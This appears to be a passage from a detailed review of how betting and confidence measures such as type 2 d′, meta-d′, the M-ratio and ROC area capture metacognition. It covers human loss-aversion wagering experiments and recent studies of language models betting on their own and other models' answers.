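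The type 2 d′ formula also assumes that the bell curves for correct and incorrect answers have the same width. Fleming and Lau cite a proof by Susan Galvin and colleagues that if this assumption holds for the type 1 decision, it fails for the type 2 one. As a result, type 2 d′ can change with willingness to bet. The ideal bettor with 84% accuracy has a type 2 d′ of 1.01 when betting high on 90% of correct answers and 1.36 when betting high on 50%, so caution alone can look like better self-knowledge.

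Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used log-probability as the measure of confidence and found unequal widths in language models too. If the widths were equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for many cut-offs would give a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.18 for Llama-3-8B-Base.

If these models bet according to their log-probabilities, and their threshold for betting rose enough to cut their false alarm rate from 50% to 16%, type 2 d′ would rise from about 1.0 to 1.2 for Mistral and fall from about 1.6 to 1.4 for Llama. A change of 0.2 between two stakes is therefore weak evidence that the stake affected how well a model can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* reports that people's discrimination drops at high stakes, and the same caution applies to that result.

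Type 2 d′ is also unreliable when nearly all the bets are the same. If a model bets high on every correct answer, H is 100% and z(H) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a trial to each cell of the table, but the result then depends on very few bets. Suppose a model bets high on all of its 100 correct answers and on 98 of its 100 incorrect ones. With the correction, d′ is 0.61, but it falls to 0.41 if the model bets high on one more of the incorrect answers.

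In the experiment with bets of 5 or 20 cents, the researchers excluded three of their 14 participants because they had done poorly in practice or made too few high bets. Confidence ratings from language models pose a similar problem. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) treats its signal detection estimates as exploratory because the models used only a narrow range of confidence ratings and were almost perfectly accurate in some conditions.

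### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

To correct for accuracy, psychologists compare a person's bets with those of an ideal bettor. They first calculate d′ for the main task, which measures how well the person tells the two kinds of stimulus apart. Then they calculate the d′ an ideal bettor would need to produce the same bets. This second figure is meta-d′, and dividing it by d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the bets reflect all the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence between the answer and the confidence judgement.

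The grammar experiment is a two-choice task, so its published averages are enough for a rough estimate of the volunteers' M-ratio. They were right 81% of the time. If they had no general preference for either answer, their d′ was 2 × z(0.81), or about 1.76. They bet high on 45% of correct judgements and 32% of wrong ones. An ideal bettor with the same d′ and the same 45% rate on correct judgements would bet high on only 9% of wrong ones. An ideal bettor with a d′ of about 0.54 would match both of the volunteers' rates, so their M-ratio is roughly 0.54/1.76, or 0.3.

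The correction works fairly well. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on data from people doing two-choice visual tasks. Meta-d′ rose steeply as the tasks became easier, while the M-ratio fell slightly. The M-ratio also tended to be higher when people were more confident overall, so a stake that makes a bettor cautious could lower it a little without affecting self-knowledge. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default measure, with at least 100 trials and with d′ above 1, since dividing by a small d′ gives unstable results. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), whose software package *metasignal* calculates all 17 measures, add that rarely used confidence levels can also make the ratios unstable.

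Rahnev also advises using questions of equal difficulty, because mixing easy and hard ones inflates the scores. A bettor who merely notices that some questions are easy can place good bets without much insight into any particular answer. Most question sets for language models mix easy and hard questions.

Meta-d′ needs a main task with two choices because it compares two measurements, one from the answers and one from the bets. When people decide whether a grating is present, the experimenter can count how often they say "yes" with and without a grating, and calculate d′ before looking at any bets. The question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no second kind of stimulus, so the experimenter can only mark each answer right or wrong and sort the bets accordingly, with no independent d′ to compare them with.

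Cacioli made this mistake in an early version of the study and later corrected it. That version used correctness in place of the two kinds of stimulus, so it calculated d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. This forced the M-ratio close to 1, and the remaining differences between models mostly reflected the widths of their bell curves.

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) has a similar problem. It calculates d′ from confidence and correctness, and its formula for meta-d′ is the formula for type 2 d′. Its figures are still useful as measures of discrimination, but its M-ratios don't show how much of the available evidence a model uses.

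One solution is to turn multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones, as a study described in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) did. Another is to start with a two-choice task. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected much of the evidence behind the answers but not all of it. The models had nothing at stake when they gave these ratings, but in separate experiments their answers shifted when the prompt described one kind of error as risky.

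### Scoring graded stakes

If a model can choose from several stakes, reducing them to "high" and "low" loses information. The experimenter can instead calculate H and F for every cut-off and plot the results as a curve, called the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC).

Suppose a model can stake 1, 5 or 10 points. It stakes 10 on 50% of its correct answers, 5 on 34% and 1 on 16%. For incorrect answers, the shares are 16%, 34% and 50%. Counting only 10 as a high bet gives an H of 50% and an F of 16%. Counting 5 as high too gives 84% and 50%. Plotting H against F and joining these results to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.73. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stake than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

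The area under the ROC curve doesn't assume bell curves, and it works for open-ended questions. It stays the same if the model raises all its stakes without changing the order of its answers or creating new ties. With only two possible stakes, the curve has just one point between its corners, and willingness to bet affects the area. The model that bet high on 50% of correct answers and 16% of incorrect ones has an area of 0.67. The more cautious model, which bet high on 16% and 2.3%, has an area of 0.57, even though its d′ is the same.

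The area also depends on accuracy, so it can rank two models in the opposite order from the M-ratio. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, DeepSeek had an area of 0.80 and an M-ratio of 0.69 when judging whether sentences were positive, while Mistral had an area of 0.67 and an M-ratio of 0.77 when telling speech from writing. DeepSeek's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better, but it had an easier task and used less of the available evidence.

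Offering a wide range of stakes may not produce graded bets. When Dai and Wang asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100, each model's three most common answers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 gave somewhat better discrimination for every model. Allowing only numbers from 60 to 100 made discrimination worse, because the models' answers still clustered near the top of the scale. If models choose stakes in the same way, a stake of 90 points may partly reflect a general tendency to choose 90.

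### What calibration error misses

Researchers often score a model's confidence by its calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. A model can score perfectly without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, by stating its overall accuracy every time.

Cacioli's study measured what calibration error leaves out. Four small open models from 2024 answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

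Since the questions were open-ended, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from Peter Dayan's *Metacognitive Information Theory* (2023). It measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, as a fraction of the original uncertainty. A value of 0 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that it shows with certainty whether the answer is correct. These are the results for the trivia questions at a temperature of 1.

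| Model | Accuracy | Type 2 ROC area | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 |

Gemma was the most accurate model but had the least informative confidence. More accurate models tended to have less informative confidence on the trivia questions, but there was no such relationship on the Google questions. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology.

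The ranking depends on correct marking, since a right answer marked wrong ends up in the wrong row of the table. Cacioli's original scoring program often marked correct answers wrong when they came inside a longer sentence, and fixing it moved Mistral from first place to third. Some errors remain, so small differences between the models may not be real. The new measure ranked the models in the same order as the ROC area did.

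The differences matter when a model can abstain. If each model answered only the half of the trivia questions it was most confident about, accuracy would rise by 26 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base (from 48% to 74%) but by only 17 for Gemma (from 63% to 80%).

Correcting Gemma's calibration would not close this gap. Replacing each of its confidence levels with the share of answers that are correct at that level would bring the calibration error close to zero. But as long as higher confidence still went with higher accuracy, the questions would stay in the same order, so Gemma would abstain on the same half and gain the same 17 points.

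## How loss aversion distorts people's bets

A loss-averse person should bet low on some answers they are fairly sure of. Their hit and false alarm rates should then show that the low bets come from caution rather than ignorance. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan tested both predictions in one experiment where people made the same kind of judgement for different amounts of money.

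### Betting on masked words

Thirteen people took part over two days. On each trial, four letters flashed near the centre of a screen before a mask hid them, and the participant decided whether they formed a word. The experimenters made each non-word by changing a vowel in a real word so that it was still pronounceable. Before the experiment, they measured how long each person needed to see the letters to be right 79% of the time. They then showed the letters for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time.

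After each judgement, the participant bet either a low stake of 50 pence or a high stake on being right. The high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10 and stayed the same throughout a block of trials. Participants won their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, but only one randomly chosen trial in each block counted towards payment. This meant the experimenters could afford to offer £10 bets, and participants still had a reason to take every bet seriously. Each person completed 1,440 trials, or about 120 for each combination of high stake and viewing time.

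As the high stake rose, people placed it after a smaller share of their correct answers, even when the letters were easiest to see. They learned the stake before they saw the letters, so a large stake could have made them try harder or panic, but they told words from non-words about as well at £10 as at £1. Their bets also followed the evidence to some extent, since they bet high more often when they had longer to look.

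The experimenters judged GY's awareness by the share of his correct answers that came with a high bet. By the same measure, people would have seemed less aware of the words when more money was at stake.

Fleming and Dolan then fitted their model of the value of money to each person's bets. The model's loss-aversion index, s, averaged 2.74 and ranged from 1.94 to 4.53. If we treat s as the loss-aversion coefficient λ, the betting threshold at even odds is 66% for the lowest value and 82% for the highest. Two participants who were both 75% sure of an answer could therefore have placed different bets, and an experimenter would have judged one more confident than the other. Fleming and Dolan warn that comparisons between patients and healthy people may be even less reliable, because loss aversion could vary more unpredictably among patients.

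A model with s fitted the bets better than one without it, by 73.2 points on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores how well a model fits the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. A difference of three points counts as strong evidence, and this one averages more than five points per participant.

But the comparison is weaker evidence for loss aversion than it seems. Both models included the unequal curvature of gains and losses, which makes bets depend on the size of the stake. Adding s mainly makes the bettor more cautious at every stake, so the result shows that people were more cautious than curvature alone would make them. Loss aversion is a likely reason, but a general preference for the safer bet could explain some of the extra caution.

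People were much more willing to bet high after answering "word" than after answering "non-word", with an average criterion of −0.16 for the first and 0.60 for the second. They stood to lose the same amount either way, so loss aversion can't easily explain the difference. It may be easier to be sure of having seen a word than of not having seen one. The difference was the same at every stake, so it doesn't undermine the main result, but it means the size of a bet can depend on which answer someone gave as well as on how much they could lose.

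### Worse discrimination at high stakes

Raising the stake mainly made people less willing to bet. They bet high less often on both correct and incorrect answers, as the model predicted. But when the letters were hardest to see, people also became worse at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. Their type 2 d′ fell from 0.91 in the £1 blocks to 0.50 in the £10 blocks, although the model had predicted a slight rise. Someone who bets high on half of their correct answers would also bet high on 18% of their wrong ones with a d′ of 0.91, and on 31% with a d′ of 0.50.

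The evidence for this drop is much weaker than the evidence for the change in willingness to bet. A general test of whether the effect of the stake on discrimination depended on viewing time found no reliable effect. Fleming and Dolan then tested a downward trend they had noticed for the faintest letters. Chance would produce such a trend only about 1% of the time, but a test prompted by the data is less convincing than one planned in advance, particularly with 13 participants.

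They give two reasons to think the drop is more than a side effect of caution. First, greater caution slightly raises type 2 d′ in their model, but they saw it fall. This is a good argument if people's evidence is distributed roughly as the model assumes. Second, the share of bad bets (high bets on wrong answers and low bets on right ones) rose from 34% in the £1 blocks to 45% in the £10 blocks. This argument is weak because caution alone can raise the share by that much when people are usually right.

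If the drop is real, high stakes may have distracted people from judging their own performance. Fleming and Dolan cite evidence that large rewards can make people perform worse. But they note that the distraction should also have made participants' word judgements worse, and it didn't.

The prospect of a loss may also change how people process the evidence, as well as how much of it they require before betting high. Clay, Clithero and colleagues (2017) argue for this kind of view in *Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias*, based on people's choices and response times in a card gambling game.

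Another possible explanation is that people's betting thresholds varied between trials. Someone might want to be 70% sure before risking £10 on one trial and 85% sure on the next, depending on their nerve. Their bets would then be a poorer guide to their confidence, and type 2 d′ would fall even if they could still tell equally well which answers were right. Fleming and Dolan call the apparent loss of awareness "potentially illusory".

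### Bets, ratings and no-loss gambling

Dienes and Seth found a similar pattern when they compared cautious people with bolder ones. In their grammar experiment, some students staked one or two sweets on each judgement, and others said whether they were guessing or sure. Afterwards, the experimenters asked 50 of the students what they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and for one of ten in a lottery with a £100 prize. The two tickets have a combined expected value of £11, so a lower total offer suggests a dislike of risk. The bettors' total offer averaged £8.30.

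Bettors who offered less for the tickets were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between their offers and their type 2 d′ was 0.52. Among students who had stated their confidence in words, the correlation was −0.28, which could be due to chance in a group of 20. The two correlations differed reliably in a statistical test.

Students who disliked risk were right less often on their high bets than other students were. Caution alone should have the opposite effect, because cautious students should save their high bets for the answers they are surest of. Dienes and Seth suggest that cautious people may be most anxious when they bet high. But the students judged each string before betting on it, so anxiety about the bet could have made the judgement worse only if it started earlier. The lottery question may also have measured more than attitude to risk,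 because a student who works out that the tickets are worth £11 may also be better at deciding when a bet is worthwhile.

Dienes and Seth then tried a form of betting with no losses. Thirty more students judged strings from the same grammars. After each judgement, the student shuffled two cards, one of which said "SWEET", and picked one without looking. They could then bet either on their judgement or on the card. They won a sweet if they bet on a correct judgement or on the "SWEET" card, and otherwise won nothing. Dienes and Seth asked students who had no preference to choose the card, so a bet on the card meant that the student trusted their judgement no more than a coin toss.

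| | Staking one or two sweets | "Guess" or "sure" | No-loss gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Strings judged correctly | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| Low-confidence responses | 63% | 46% | 28% |
| Accuracy when confidence was high minus accuracy when it was low | 10.5 points | 15.2 points | 17 points |
| Correlation of that difference with the lottery offer | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

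Students were far more willing to back their own judgement when they couldn't lose a sweet. They bet on the card instead only 28% of the time, whereas students who could lose a sweet made the low bet 63% of the time. The no-loss group also judged strings more accurately, by six percentage points, which may have justified some of their extra confidence but seems too little to explain such a large difference in betting.

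The no-loss bets were also at least as informative as the stakes. The accuracy gap between high and low confidence was larger with no-loss gambling, though chance could still explain this (p = 0.089). Even when the students chose to bet on the card, they classified 58% of the strings correctly, so they knew slightly more than they realised. Fear of losing sweets can't explain why they chose the card, because the no-loss bets put no sweets at risk.

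Dienes and Seth's evidence doesn't support their claim that they can rule out all but a tiny effect of risk aversion on no-loss gambling. They give a range of −0.03 to 0.11 for the correlation of 0.04, but with 30 people the range should be about −0.33 to 0.39. The same measure gave a correlation of 0.32 for the students who staked sweets, and the difference could easily be chance. How often students bet on themselves is better evidence that no-loss gambling reduces caution.

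The later paper *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* compared three ways of measuring people's confidence in a perceptual task: a finer-grained version of no-loss gambling, a method based on stakes, and a plain numerical rating. The results also favoured no-loss gambling, because the confidence it measured best matched the predictions of signal detection theory. The researchers suggest that stakes did worse partly because of risk aversion and partly because people had to translate a probability into an amount to stake, which may add errors.

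### Why low stakes can look like reluctance

In *Measuring consciousness*, Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) compared bets with two kinds of rating and judged bets the worst of the three. Thirty-six people in Brussels and Aarhus saw a circle, square, diamond or triangle for 16 to 192 milliseconds and said which shape it was. Twelve then rated how clearly they had seen it, from "no experience" to "a clear experience". Another 12 rated their confidence in the answer on a four-point scale. The remaining 12 bet €5, €10, €15 or €20 of imaginary money on being right.

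| | Clarity rating | Confidence rating | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the lowest point on the scale | 27.9% | 36.6% | 42.0% |
| Increase in the odds of a correct answer for each step up the scale | 6.3 times | 3.8 times | 3.9 times |
| Shortest display at which accuracy at the lowest point beat chance | 80 ms | 64 ms | 48 ms |

Someone guessing among four shapes would be right 25% of the time. People who said they had seen nothing did only slightly better, whereas people who staked €5 were right 42% of the time. The experimenters concluded that bettors knew more than their bets revealed, and thought the risk of losing had made them reluctant to show it, even though the money was imaginary.

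But the 42% can be explained without reluctance. With four possible answers, someone can know a good deal and still be more likely to be wrong than right. If the bets paid even odds, as in the 2007 experiments, anyone less than 50% sure should have staked the minimum of €5. Someone who was 42% sure would therefore have staked €5 every time, even without loss aversion. The 42% is an average over easy and hard trials, so some of these bets may still have been too cautious, but the average alone isn't evidence of that.

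Sandberg and colleagues also criticised the bettors' stakes as a crude measure, because people rarely chose €10 or €15. But people who bet to maximise their expected winnings would have no reason to choose those stakes.

The clarity ratings did best in this comparison, but they measure visual experience, not confidence. To judge betting as a measure of confidence, we should compare the bets with the confidence ratings, and those results were close. One step up the scale was about as informative about accuracy in both groups. People who gave the lowest confidence rating were right 36.6% of the time, 5.4 percentage points below those who made the lowest bet. The experimenters found this difference statistically reliable, but their test treated every trial as independent, even though the trials came from only 12 people per group. A few unusually cautious bettors could therefore have caused much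 of the difference.

Psychologists have also criticised the use of bets on decisions like those in the Iowa gambling task. In *Don't bet on it!*, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2014) argue against using wagers to measure awareness in decisions under uncertainty.

### The case for betting anyway

The main argument for wagering was that people would reveal more of what they know if they could win a prize, but Dienes and Seth's bettors, who wagered sweets, expressed less confidence than the students who were simply asked about theirs. Cash, which might motivate people more than sweets, apparently did not make bets more informative. In the 2007 grammar experiment, where people bet cash, accuracy was only about 8 percentage points higher on high bets than on low ones, compared with 10.5 points for sweets, although these were separate experiments with different volunteers.

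Betting money may affect people's performance on the task more than rating their confidence does. Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Persaud and McLeod in which people performed better when they could profit from their answers, but not when they were asked to rate their confidence. If betting makes people concentrate harder, their bets may not show how confident they would ordinarily be. In brain imaging studies, if high bets are more exciting than low ones, brain activity that seems to reflect awareness may come from the excitement.

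Asking people directly how confident they are leaves the threshold problem in place, because people also use ratings differently. Jimenez and colleagues add that the same person may change their standard during a session. With a bet, unlike a phrase such as "fairly confident", an experimenter can at least calculate how confident someone without loss aversion should be before betting high, and measure how far a person's bets depart from that threshold.

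Bets are most useful with subjects who can't give a reliable verbal rating. Ted Ruffman and colleagues tested whether three-year-olds can understand that someone has a false belief before they can express this in words. Young children may not understand what "sure" means, so the experimenters gave them ten counters to divide between the places a story character might go. The children could later exchange counters for stickers. According to Persaud, the children tended to bet heavily on their wrong spoken predictions, even though their eyes moved to the right place. Dienes and Seth add that the children adjusted their bets when the experimenters varied the probabilities, so they seem to have understood how to bet.

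Wendy Shields and other researchers have trained rhesus monkeys to stake tokens on their judgements about what they have seen or remembered. The monkeys were more accurate when they staked more. They were also well above chance when they staked the least, which could mean that they had knowledge they weren't aware of. But a loss-averse monkey that was moderately sure of its answer would also stake the least. Experimenters have told human participants to bet high on a vague hunch, but they can't tell a monkey to do that.

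Fleming and Dolan accept that the ease of using a non-verbal method may outweigh its drawbacks with animals and children, as long as experimenters watch for apparent changes in awareness caused by the payoffs. Dienes and Seth recommend trying no-loss gambling with these subjects too. They also caution against treating a good bet as proof of awareness, since animals might learn to bet well without it. Axel Cleeremans and colleagues had shown in 2007 that even simple machine learning programs can learn to bet well.

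### When the money is hypothetical

People sometimes stop being loss averse when they can't really lose anything. In *Loss, gain and choice difficulty in gambling patients* (2024), Freinhofer, Schwartenbeck and colleagues offered 144 mixed gambles to 23 patients in treatment for gambling disorder and 20 people without it. Each gamble had an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, both between €10 and €43. The researchers considered it unethical to have the patients gamble with real money, so all the gambles were hypothetical.

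Freinhofer and colleagues calculated loss aversion (λ) by comparing how strongly each person's choices depended on the possible loss and on the possible gain. It averaged 1.03 among people without gambling disorder and 0.93 among the patients, and neither group was reliably loss averse. Participants preferred gambles with larger gains and smaller losses, so they weren't choosing at random. But brain scans showed that larger gains did not increase activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, although they had in an earlier study that used real money. The researchers suggest that people may have found the imaginary gains less rewarding.

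The experiment slightly understates how cautious people can be. The researchers had to leave out two people who refused every gamble, because they couldn't calculate λ for them. These two may have been the most loss averse. The calculation also ignores any fixed tendency to refuse gambles, so someone could have a λ of 1 and still turn down most of them.

The experiment also doesn't show that hypothetical money caused the low values, because nobody played for real money as a comparison. The values may also have been low because the gains and losses covered the same range. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, argue that loss aversion depends on the amounts people have come across. On this view, a €20 loss seems larger than a €20 gain to someone who has seen many gains above €20 but few losses above it. In four experiments, they made loss aversion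 disappear or even reverse by changing the ranges of gains and losses that people saw.

However, the range can't fully explain people's caution, because people in Fleming and Dolan's experiment were cautious even though they could win or lose the same amounts. They played for real money, which fits the idea that real losses matter, but they were also betting on their own answers rather than on a coin toss.

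Wang and colleagues provide a hint that this second difference matters. The students in their study bet play money both on pie charts that displayed the odds and on cards from decks they had to learn about. In the more complex version of the task, a person with no aversion to risk should have switched to the high bet once the chance that the deck was good reached 50%. For the cards, the researchers estimated this chance from the outcomes each student had seen.

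One group of 16 students was paid for a single pie-chart bet, chosen at random. They began to bet high more often than not when the probability of winning reached 0.58. Another group of 20 was paid for every bet, but $50 in the game was worth only 2.5 cents. They switched to betting high at 0.52, which is close to neutral. When the same 20 students bet on the cards at the same rate, they switched at 0.70. With so little to lose, they were hardly cautious when they could see the odds, but they were still cautious when they had to judge the odds themselves. The two groups also did the tasks in a different order and had different amounts of practice, so the payments may not explain why the second group bet more boldly on the pie charts.

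Other people have remained loss averse when the money was hypothetical. The students in Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's study, for example, were mildly loss averse. Zhao and colleagues found a higher average λ with real payouts, but they also used different gambles and calculated λ differently, so we can't attribute the difference to the real payouts.

This affects which human results we should compare with a language model's. When we tell a model that it will lose 10 points for a wrong answer, the loss is usually as imaginary as the €43 that Freinhofer and colleagues' participants could lose. A λ near 1 wouldn't show that the model differs from people, because people can behave the same way when they gamble for imaginary money. If the model's λ is closer to 2, it is treating hypothetical losses more as people treat real ones. It could have learned to do that from text about real losses.

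## Whether language models' bets follow their confidence

Loss aversion can distort a language model's bets only if the bets depend on the model's confidence. In an early test, Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, put 187 yes-or-no questions about causes to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. One question was whether a nurse's mistake had caused the early death of a man with terminal cancer. After each answer, the model had to name fair odds that it was right, knowing that someone else could then choose which side of a $1 bet to take, which gave the model a reason to name odds that matched its confidence.

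GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 on 55% of the questions, and on 81% when the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked only for fair odds. On a yes-or-no question, odds of 1:1 imply 50% confidence, but GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, which would justify odds of 2:1. When asked to reconsider the answers it had given even odds, it kept 96% of them. The researchers concluded that it had probably misunderstood betting odds.

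GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral may have written their odds in opposite ways. GPT-4 Turbo gave odds of 1:1 or lower on every question, while Mistral gave odds above 1:1 on nearly all of them. Pawitan and Holmes therefore inverted any odds below 1, but even then the odds were related to accuracy only for GPT-4o. Most later experiments avoid this problem by fixing the odds and asking the model only how much to stake.

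### Large stakes on other models' answers

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking bet a fictional currency on whether six other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. The bettors saw the questions and a short description of each model, but not its name or answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R2 and DeepSeek R1 each got between 90% and 97% of the 100 questions right, while Claude 3 Haiku got 38% and Gemma 2 2B got 22%.

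For each answer, the bettor forecast "right" or "wrong" and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins at even odds. Each game had four rounds of 150 bets, with results after each round. Bettors started with a million coins and could not stake more in a round than they had. Each of the three models played the game three times, for 5,400 bets in all.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
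| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Todasco interprets the stakes as a clear signal of confidence, and they may be. But the bettors were judging other models, partly from those models' track records, and a model could do this well and still judge its own answers badly. Todasco also didn't ask the bettors how confident they were, so we can compare the stakes with accuracy but not with stated confidence.

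The link between stake size and accuracy is also weaker than the table suggests, because the bettors became both richer and more accurate as the game went on. The average bankroll at the start of each round was 1.0, 1.5, 2.6 and 4.3 million coins, and the share of correct forecasts rose from 75% to 79%, 84% and 87%. A bettor that ignored confidence and divided its bankroll equally among each round's 150 bets would stake about 6,700 coins per bet in the first round, 10,000 in the second, 17,000 in the third and 29,000 in the fourth. Its stakes of up to 10,000 coins would all come from the first two rounds, where 77% of forecasts were correct, and its larger stakes from the last two, where 86% were. In the real data, 75% of forecasts with stakes of up to 10,000 coins were correct, compared with 90% of those with larger stakes. More than half of that gap could therefore appear even if stakes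 were unrelated to confidence.

The growth of the bankrolls can't explain the largest stakes. No bettor was right more than 89.3% of the time in any round, and at that rate about 18 of the 170 largest bets should have lost, but only two did. The bettors could still have achieved nearly the same result by knowing which models were good. Someone who always staked heavily on DeepSeek R1 would have been right 97% of the time without looking at the questions. In six of the nine games, the bettor forecast that all four strong models would get every question right.

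The bettors were told to finish with as many coins as possible. Expected winnings rise in proportion to the stake, so the best plan was to put 100,000 coins on each of the surest forecasts until the coins ran out, and one coin on everything else. In the first round, this plan would require about ten large bets and 140 tiny ones. A bettor following it and backing only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R2 would have finished with about 12 million coins on average. The real bettors averaged 6.7 million, and four-fifths of their stakes were between 1,001 and 40,000 coins. Loss aversion alone would not produce these middling stakes, although a bettor with logarithmic utility might spread its coins this way.

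The bettors did not earn more by varying their stakes than they would have with equal stakes. With the same forecasts, dividing the whole bankroll equally in every round would have produced an average of 7.0 million coins. Five of the nine games ended below their equal-stakes result, either because the bettor left coins unstaked or because it put too many on the wrong forecasts. All three of Qwen's games ended above their equal-stakes results, so Qwen's stakes are the best evidence that a model was betting more when it had good reason to.

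Yet Qwen also made the least informative bets. In the first round of its second game, it staked one coin on each of the 150 forecasts. Because the stakes were identical, they could not show which forecasts it trusted more. It was right on 70% of the forecasts and won 60 coins, whereas larger equal stakes would have won 400,000. In the next round it nearly doubled its money. The one-coin stakes may have been a way to see some results before risking more.

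### Bets on a model's own answers

In *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a set of tests of what models know about their own abilities, 16 models bet on their own answers. After answering a question, the model bet between 1 and 10 points, gaining them if it was right and losing them if it was wrong. The models included DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b, Mistral Large, Phi-4, Qwen3-Next-80B and several sizes of Llama and Gemma.

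Wang then converted the bets into probabilities, with 10 points counting as complete certainty, and measured how far these probabilities were from the models' accuracy. The average calibration error ranged from 0.08 for the best model to 0.53 for the worst. But these errors don't show that the models were overconfident. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it earns the most by betting 10 points every time. Wang's method would treat those bets as 100% confidence and give the model a calibration error of 0.40. Wang acknowledges that the payoffs are not a proper scoring rule, which means a model can earn more by not revealing its true confidence.

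Wang's main measure, the "MIRROR gap", compares a model's accuracy when it has to bet with its accuracy when it simply answers, without using the size of the bets. The gap averaged 17 percentage points. Wang describes it as overconfidence, but the models were right more often when they had to bet. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, got 77% of questions right with a bet and 50% without one.

Some of this improvement may come from the answer format, because the betting prompt also told models exactly how to lay out their reply. Wang checked this by having three models use the same layout with a confidence rating from 1 to 10 in place of the bet. Average accuracy was 57% for plain answers, 61% with a rating and 71% with a bet. The comparison is rough, because the ratings covered 200 questions and the other two figures only about 125 of them. If the difference is real, asking for a bet changes the answers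 as well as revealing confidence in them, much as people in Persaud and McLeod's work performed better when they could profit. Todasco's models were also slightly more accurate when betting (81.5%) than when forecasting without stakes (79.1%), though chance could explain that difference.

A better test of whether bets follow confidence is to compare them with other ways a model can show doubt. Wang gave models the same questions in separate conversations where they could skip the question, choose an easier one or use a tool such as a web search. When skipping was allowed, a right answer earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 1 and a skip earned 1. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns 3p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.5. That is also the threshold for a large bet at even odds, so a model that maximises its expected points should skip exactly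 the questions on which it would bet the minimum.

To measure agreement, Wang ranked the questions by each sign of confidence, including how much the model hedged in an ordinary answer, and averaged the correlations between the rankings. DeepSeek R1 had the highest average of eight models, at 0.36. Five of the others were between −0.04 and 0.11, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at −0.06. This suggests that no single sense of confidence guided all these choices in the models. But the averages include crude signals such as answer length, so the bets may agree better with skipping than these figures suggest.

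Wang also told models how they had done in one subject and then compared their bets on that subject with their bets on an unrelated one. For most of the 15 models tested, the feedback made almost no difference to their bets. Some of the feedback was deliberately false, but accurate feedback also had little effect.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these betting experiments. Its 20 models include Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In five of the six tasks, the model chose an answer, then said whether it would keep or withdraw it and, separately, whether it would bet that the answer was correct. The sample questions mention no stake or odds, so we can't calculate how confident a model should have been before betting.

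Cacioli reports the bets for only six questions, all trick questions in a task about made-up words such as "blicket" and "dax". Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, and each time they kept the answer and bet on it. This shows that models can be thoroughly misled about their own accuracy, but without the bets on other questions we can't tell a model with poor judgement from one that bets on everything.

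Models differ widely in how they keep and withdraw answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by an average of 39 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers even though nearly all of them were correct, so its withdrawals reflect its caution much more than its knowledge.

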